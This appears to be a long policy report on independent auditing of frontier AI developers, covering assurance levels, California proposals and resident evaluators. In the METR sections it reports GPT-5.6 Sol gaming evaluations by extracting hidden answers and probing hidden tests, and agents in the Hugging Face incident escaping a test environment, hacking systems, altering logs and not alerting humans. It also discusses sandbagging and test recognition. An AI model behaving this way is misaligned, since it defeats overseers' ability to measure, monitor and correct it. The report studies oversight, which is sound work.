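The Government Operations Agency answered in mid-November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that recommends making independent oversight compulsory. The IVO advocate Gillian Hadfield was one of the report's four outside advisers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. Because this work would be continuous, the choice between six-monthly and yearly audits would matter less.

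The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The admission deserves weight because METR has an interest in appearing independent. Neither September law deals with this pressure. State assignment would greatly reduce it, because an auditor could no longer lose its next job by annoying the client.

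A less promising proposal would add a surcharge to the fees companies pay auditors and spend the money on a public computing service. The surcharge would discourage audits while they remain voluntary. Once audits were compulsory, a surcharge proportional to the fee would still give developers another reason to prefer a cheap one.

None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and members could introduce bills from 7 December. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act would probably block compulsory audits in California but not AB 1405, which regulates auditors rather than developers. Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom as governor, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which California could enact without waiting for licensed auditors.

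## What an audit could examine, and how much it could prove

The Illinois Act and the two federal texts specify what an auditor must judge, but not how deeply the auditor must look. Two firms auditing the same developer under the same law could both sign a favourable report, even if one spent three weeks reading documents that the company selected and the other spent six months inside its systems. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry a grade so that readers can tell such reports apart. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, with the auditor relying less on the company's word at each higher level.

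The idea comes from accounting and similar fields. "Limited" assurance means a reviewer made a modest check and saw nothing wrong, while "reasonable" assurance means the higher confidence of a full audit and corresponds to AAL-2. The scale goes higher because its authors expect some AI systems to become dangerous enough to justify more assurance.

### The four assurance levels

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor examines a single AI system, usually for a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions of the model, switch its filters on and off, and read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company also provides an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards and signed statements about how it trained the model. The auditor can run private tests for dangerous abilities, make some attempts to defeat the safeguards and interview key staff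 about who reports to whom. Such an audit can find abilities that standard tests reveal and safeguards that fail in basic ways. It cannot show whether staff do what the documents describe, or whether the company has another model it did not mention.

An AAL-2 audit (moderate assurance) takes at least several months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor sees part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, and records of how the company allocated its computing power. The company also hands over its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A statistical signature of the model helps to confirm that customers receive the version the auditor tested. An AAL-2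 audit can catch negligence, broken procedures and cherry-picked results in the areas the auditor samples. It would probably miss a secret training run or a sustained cover-up.

AAL-3, or high assurance, is closer to permanent supervision. A lead auditor works with the company for several years, has full access to model weights and training data, and may examine any decision as managers make it. Automated monitoring tracks changes to the models and the use of computing power, and a certificate stops being valid when something important changes. The auditor could state that the company had done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, but only on the assumption that nobody had tampered with the monitoring. At this level the company no longer pays the auditor, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself.

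At AAL-4, or very high assurance, the auditors assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers inspect data centres at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The hardware signs cryptographic records of what it has run. Brundage and colleagues have this level in mind for agreements between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word. Even then, an evasion technique the designers had not thought of could succeed.

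| Level | Time needed | Rough cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Early pilots already done |
| AAL-2 | Several months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, without a break | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

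The authors call their cost figures very uncertain, and the estimate for AAL-4 looks low for a scheme with several full teams and unannounced inspections. The two later dates assume that large investments begin soon.

### Why the authors start with the two lower levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this group might consist of companies that, in the past year, had produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. Their reasoning is partly practical, because auditors could already do AAL-1 work, while AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They also consider cost. A deeper audit is worth paying for where a wrong conclusion would do the most harm, which is most likely with the most capable models.

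AAL-1 is a sensible minimum for voluntary audits but a poor one for audits required by law. A compliance audit is meant to discover whether staff skipped a procedure, and an auditor who largely accepts the company's account without verifying it can't do that reliably. An auditor under the Illinois Act would therefore need AAL-2 methods for records and interviews, though seldom for testing the model. The scale gives both kinds of work a single grade, so a legal version would be better if it graded them separately.

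Repeating AAL-2 audits every six months would keep auditors on site for much of the year. The fees should be bearable, since two audits a year at $1 million each would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.4 per cent of that revenue.

By May 2026, METR had gone some way beyond AAL-1. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to confidential information on how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That may well be right, but METR also used a questionnaire, and conclusions based on a company's answers share AAL-1's main weakness.

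### What an organisation-wide audit examines

An auditor can assess a product correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The public version of a model may be well protected while a business partner uses a version with fewer safeguards. Engineers may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. A company may secure its customer interface but protect its stored weights poorly, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

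For that reason the authors want auditors to study the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Their approach covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The federal texts do not include social harms of this kind in their definition of catastrophic risk. The table applies the approach to five subjects that matter most for the audits Congress and Illinois have in mind.

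| Subject | Evidence to ask for | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use | List of all models and versions; records of computing use; permissions and monitoring logs for AI agents | Do staff use a powerful model that nobody assessed? |
| Information security | Logs of access to the weights; reports from hired attackers; hardware settings | Who could have copied the weights last month? |
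| Safety decisions | Release checklists; approval emails; board minutes; interviews | Did managers approve the release before the test results arrived? |
| Incident handling | Incident reports; user complaints; staff messages; records of repairs | How long did staff take to act on a warning? |
| The developer's own tests | Questions, scoring rules and full outputs, including from unreported runs | Did the company leave out its worst result? |

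Internal models are the hardest subject to cover fully, because outsiders may not know that a model exists. Auditors can look for undeclared models using records of computing power. If a company's declared projects account for 80 per cent of what its chips could have done, the auditor can ask about the other 20. The gap might come from idle machines or from an undeclared training run. This accounting is technically difficult, so at the lower assurance levels auditors mostly have to trust the company's totals. They can test in-house safeguards more directly. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents.

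Security is the easiest subject to staff, since many firms already test company networks by trying to break into them. The lead auditor still needs to see their reports and check that somebody has covered attacks specific to AI, such as slipping harmful examples into training data. A successful break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they are strong, because a foreign intelligence service may have more time and skill than the hired team.

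Complete records of safety decisions can still mislead. A safety team may have signed every item on a checklist because managers gave it two days and made clear what answer they wanted. Interviews can help reveal such pressure, which the completed forms would not show. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the federal regulator. The surveys predate two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Some 39 per cent of respondents felt undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

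An auditor reviewing incidents worries mainly about what the company's log leaves out. One way to check is to pick public complaints from users or researchers and see whether each appears in the log, who dealt with it and what changed. Near misses deserve as much attention as actual harm, because in aviation and nuclear power they have often preceded serious accidents.

The auditor should set the questions and the pass mark before seeing any results from the developer's own tests. Otherwise, the auditor could easily settle on whichever measure gives a tidy answer. The auditor should also define the measures rather than just confirm the company's. If the company refuses access to any of this evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as accountants do.

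A fixed cycle suits only part of this list. The paper proposes yearly or half-yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, safety culture and general security. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and automatic monitoring would cover filter settings and other fast-changing details. Outside reviews of company reports have so far followed no regular schedule. METR, for example, published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026.

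### One claim about cyberattacks at two levels

Suppose an invented developer, Corvale, claims that its new model is below its cyber threshold. The framework sets that threshold at the ability to break into well-defended company networks without human help. Corvale's evidence is an internal test in which the model failed to enter any of 20 simulated networks.

An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks on the claim. The auditor makes 60 attempts on private test networks, using a version with the refusals removed, and all of them fail. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this result is compatible with a true success rate of almost 5 per cent. A criminal making 100 attempts at that rate would almost certainly get in at least once. The auditor also has only Corvale's account of how it ran the original 20 tests.

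An AAL-2 auditor has several months and can read the logs, and finds that Corvale gave the model only two hours for each network and only basic tools. The auditor repeats the test with more time and better tools, looks for signs of sandbagging, and makes 600 attempts without success. The true success rate is therefore probably below 0.5 per cent. At that upper limit, 100 attempts would still give the criminal a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that real networks resemble the simulated ones, which more attempts cannot establish.

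| Statement | AAL-1 auditor | AAL-2 auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Our testing did not find the ability | Can sign | Can sign, after a harder search |
| Corvale ran its tests as it described | Cannot sign | Can sign for the tests it repeated |
| Customers receive the version we tested | Cannot sign | Can sign |
| Managers followed the release procedure | Cannot sign | Can sign for this release |
| The model is below the threshold | Cannot sign | Can give as an opinion, with its assumptions |

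Most of what AAL-2 adds concerns Corvale's conduct. The auditor also has a stronger opinion about the model's ability, but still no proof. That opinion doesn't cover a more capable version that Corvale uses only in-house, unless the auditor examined that version too.

Readers have to check that an auditor's opinion addresses the same claim the developer made, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but places all of them below High in AI self-improvement. METR (2026) had tested the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that it did not reach OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. A model could reach High without reaching Critical, so METR's conclusion does not confirm OpenAI's claim that the models are below High.

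METR's judgement also rested partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress, because METR's own measurement had failed. OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve the report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them and that the evaluation was no substitute for formal oversight.

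### How the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed

METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, then estimating the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, and more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work.

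| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle interval runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and that the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

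If a framework required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would not need them under METR's usual method but would under either of the others. METR's usual method is reasonable for judging whether Sol can do the work honestly. It is less suitable for questions about cyberattacks, because extracting hidden code from a test is itself some evidence of skill at breaking into software.

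The highest figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, because the suite has too few long ones. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, because it can then no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. Developing longer tasks is slow. If three people each completed 20 new 270-hour tasks to establish how long a person needs, they would work 16,200 hours in total, or nearly eight years for one full-time employee. Testers can estimate the times instead, but that adds another source of error. An auditor who needs new, harder tests every six months would struggle to keep up.

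### When a model can recognise a test

A test result is also hard to interpret if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment a good deal. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. Given METR's findings, an auditor can't safely assume that such scheming is still in the future, though the findings don't show that it has begun.

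Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can recognise the test. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a harmless model passes the test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 80 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

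METR took some comfort from Sol's open misbehaviour, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these incidents, it would probably catch worse ones. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but it makes a model's behaviour hard for an assessor to interpret, because good behaviour can be a warning as well as bad. METR thinks testers cannot settle the matter by examining a model before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. It also credits OpenAI with not training the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its chain of thought, which would have made the chain of thought useless as evidence.

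Auditors have made more progress in keeping their questions secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described evaluations in which it could not see the test questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the questions and weights were encrypted and sent to a protected area of Google's computers, after each side had approved the code that would run there. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way with unused questions from a standard safety suite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the answers either, so it could not train on the questions or answers afterwards.

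This solves a problem that has spoiled many earlier tests, though so far only for a small model. A model can still recognise a test, because it has to read the secret question to answer it, and the question can still look like an exam question.

### Why adequacy assessments suffer more than compliance audits

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks what people at the company did, which usually leaves records. Suppose a framework requires the developer to measure a model's time horizon before release, count cheating as failure and send the result to a safety committee. An auditor of GPT-5.6 Sol could have checked all of this from logs, emails and interviews. The company would have complied if it reported 11.3 hours on time, even if the true figure is 270 hours.

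An adequacy assessor also has to decide which figure is closer to the truth and whether the safeguards would be strong enough if the higher one were right. Judging adequacy means predicting what the model will do for users and attackers nobody has yet observed, and tests are the main evidence for that prediction. Under the balancing standard in the June federal draft, an error in the tests would directly distort the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

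Compliance audits still depend partly on the quality of the company's tests. As with the invented biological rule, a bad measurement can prevent the rule under audit from applying. If a company promises "state-of-the-art" evaluations, the auditor also has to judge whether its tests meet that standard. Legislators could reduce this difficulty by requiring frameworks to specify how the company will score cheating and what it will do if a result is unclear. A rule that treated any unclear result as above the threshold would be easy to audit and would give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

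Compliance audits also have a weakness, because staff can lose, alter or never create the records. Deeper access greatly reduces this weakness. An auditor who has automatic logs and the right to question anyone is much harder to deceive than one who sees only selected documents. Access also helps an adequacy assessor, particularly in checking whether a model behaves differently in real use. But it cannot provide a longer set of tasks, or a method for telling a safe model from one that recognises the test.

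Repeating the audit every six months also helps less with assessing adequacy than with checking compliance. A compliance auditor will have six months of new logs on the company's conduct, but an adequacy assessor who reruns the same saturated tests will probably get the same unclear answer about a more capable model. The useful interval for adequacy assessments therefore depends partly on how quickly testing methods improve, which no statute can set. An honest assessor will sometimes have to report that the available tests cannot show whether a model is safe enough, and neither federal text makes clear what should then happen to the developer.

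## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, three outsiders got far deeper access to a developer's records than most earlier testers had. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, coordinated with one another without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would assess the models' behaviour and that this work would inform OpenAI's own report.

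METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared four weeks later, on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026) is a copy.

### Seven questions about the models

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident.

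The investigation was neither a compliance audit nor an adequacy assessment. The investigators had no standard to hold OpenAI to, and their agreement excluded judging how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. This period left out the agents' unauthorised communication during training in May and an attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July.

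According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for a broader investigation, in which outsiders would trace such misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies would address those causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

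### What the investigators could see

The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | A draft with no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
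| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete records, and the discovery that agents had altered some transcripts |

Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up, and decoded them into more than 70,000 messages and files. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

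The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of records. They could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI also said it could not supply exact timestamps for individual actions in the time available. The investigators estimated them from clues in the transcripts, usually to within a minute, though a few estimates may be off by hours.

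The investigators were initially missing many of the relevant records. On 3 August, they proposed a broader set of data to check whether they had seen everything relevant. They offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would take too long. The investigators then tried to find the agent that had written each of 100 random messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then collected the broader set of data and invited the investigators back.

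With the larger set, they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their records, although for six of these they did not find the exact action. METR concludes that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board. One miss in 100 supports about 95 per cent at the usual confidence level, so "well over" slightly overstates the result, but the coverage was still very good. Any auditor who depends on records chosen by the company could use the same method. The check was also worthwhile here, because an investigation that ended on schedule after two days would have missed the altered transcripts.

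### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). If the average was 2 million, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all at an ordinary speed. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The investigators wrote instructions for twelve searches, such as one for agents that tried to warn a human, and had the model run each search over every transcript. The model explained what was happening in each relevant entry and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random sample, then wrote up their conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve searches, they didn't have time to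 read and use much of the final output.

The AI readers made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

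These errors affect some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board comes from fairly mechanical counting, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on a model detecting deception, and METR warns that its searches could have missed stronger examples. An auditor who uses AI this way should say which conclusions a person has checked against the original records.

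### The findings and OpenAI's own account

METR found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. The searches found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate.

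OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR's. The two agree on the main events and on which models took part, but they differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their test. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could make a false solution look genuine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post, comes closer to METR's view and notes that some agents continued for days after they had the correct answer. The difference matters to auditors because a developer can deal with stolen answers by protecting them better, whereas a model that tries to fool its examiner undermines every kind of test.

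METR's and OpenAI's accounts of the records also appear to conflict. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the log show something other than what happened, though every case it found was a small and obvious trial. OpenAI states in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a separate record, but neither organisation explains the difference. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking it. The federal bills require the developer and assessor to exchange responses, which would probably have produced an explanation.

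OpenAI's account gives much more detail about the company's own failings. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to the same hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident, and that its system for monitoring chains of thought had not been running on these tests. Axios reported the early warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A compliance auditor would most want to know about these matters, and the public has only OpenAI's word for all of them. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and CrowdStrike's work is not a public audit.

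*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost no verbatim model reasoning, unlike METR's. This is fair of the technical report, but OpenAI's shorter post quotes a good deal of model reasoning.

### Who paid, and who could edit

METR's estimate of $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI covers only the use of AI models, not the time spent by the investigators and OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work. It raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last, and without that increase they would have read much less.

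The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol in their analysis, although it had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Stan writes only that the model was from the same family as one in the attack. METR says it noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have detected any.

The choice of model to read the material seems a more serious problem than the free usage. Investigators do not profit from credits they use on the job, whereas a biased model can distort the findings without anyone noticing. Using a rival's model would normally mean sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. A better solution would be to run an openly available model on OpenAI's premises and have it reread a random sample. It might read less well, but it would be less likely to share the first model's biases, and people could examine the cases where the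 two disagreed.

OpenAI also had considerable control over the text. It commented on several drafts, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. A reader responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested that legislation should require companies to grant both after serious incidents.

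METR replies that it accepts no payment for assessing risk, is funded by donations, and has a policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest. For this investigation, it secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the work. It marked paraphrases in the text and stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One noted removal concerned how the main model was trained and used.

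These safeguards let readers judge how far to trust the report, but they don't make METR independent of OpenAI's goodwill. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Even an organisation that refuses all fees can still depend on companies to invite it back. A legal right of access would largely remove that pressure, whoever paid for the computing.

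Free credits can also make an investigator careless. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that thieves had stolen one of its access keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given it. METR did not notice because it was accustomed to heavy usage. A large bill might have alerted it sooner. METR believes the thieves reached no sensitive information, but the episode supports the case for having reviewers read secret records on the developer's premises, as OpenAI arranged here.

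### From one incident to a whole company

The investigation is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can do useful work quickly. Three people reconstructed a very complicated week in six days on site and published within a month. But they had some advantages an auditor would lack. They knew something had gone wrong, roughly when, and which test was involved. OpenAI also wanted an explanation, and its researchers had already begun to look for one.

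An auditor examining six months of a company's work would have to search far more records for problems nobody had reported. The model usage cost $400,000 for about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. The table applies that rate to random samples large enough to give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case of a problem.

| Transcripts with the problem | Cost if the AI reader misses nothing | Cost if it misses half the cases |
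|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $9 million | $18 million |

Ordinary transcripts would be shorter and take less work to read. Even so, sampling is practical for common problems but not for very rare ones, unless the auditor has some idea where to look. The auditor would also need to cover security, governance and release decisions, for which there may be no transcripts.

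A periodic inspection could also miss the warning signs because of its timing. The first message that one agent left for others dates from 12 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face began 60 days later, on 11 July. An auditor who inspected current logs on one day every six months would have about a one-in-three chance of doing so within that period. With a yearly inspection, the chance would be about one in six. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it improved that system with the benefit of hindsight.

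A periodic audit would have been more likely to find the missing monitoring than to catch the agents during the incident. Such a gap lasts until someone closes it, and an auditor could find it by asking for a list of all tests and checking which ones had a monitor running. Whether the gap breached OpenAI's framework would depend on what the framework promised.

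## Resident evaluators and government testing as alternatives

A company can loosen its safeguards, or its AI agents can start to misbehave, the day after a periodic auditor leaves. One way to close this gap is to keep outside evaluators inside the company all year. Another is for the government to test models itself, preferably before release. By late November 2026, Anthropic had begun an arrangement with resident evaluators, and OpenAI had started a more limited one. Government testers already examine some models with the developers' consent, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make government review compulsory.

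### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the team would verify that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as intended, both during and after training. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees.

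Amodei's wider aim was to slow the growth of AI capabilities, partly through agreements among companies. Each company would need to verify that its rivals were complying, and he sees resident evaluators as the way to do this. A six-monthly audit would work poorly for this purpose, because a company that broke an agreement in January could finish training a new model before the auditor returned in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes his more modest claim that residents can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it says it does.

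Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which contains a weaker promise. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the audit clause, under which each company works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is closer to a compliance audit than an adequacy assessment, since a weak filter can operate as intended. The clause sets no interval or minimum level of access, so one brief assessment might satisfy it. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

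The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also fails to define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these definitions.

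### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

About a month after its pledge, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

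CNA reports that, in negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic settled on three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. METR is in the top tier, which combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to the middle tier's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

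METR's first published assessment under these terms shows how much a company can still withhold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

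Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of the exercise. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts cannot check whether the evidence supports a different conclusion. Giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy would help a lot. The June federal draft would have sent audit reports to CAISI, but neither METR nor Anthropic has announced an equivalent for Anthropic's voluntary arrangement.

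### OpenAI's narrower programme

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training |
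| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | The behaviour of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers correct it |

These are good subjects, and two of them concern training, which testers of finished models rarely see. But nobody on the list is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its safety framework as a whole. Goodfire is also partly a consultant, so under California's AB 1405 it could not later audit a training process it had materially helped design.

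Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months rather than permanently, with access limited to the agreed scope. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

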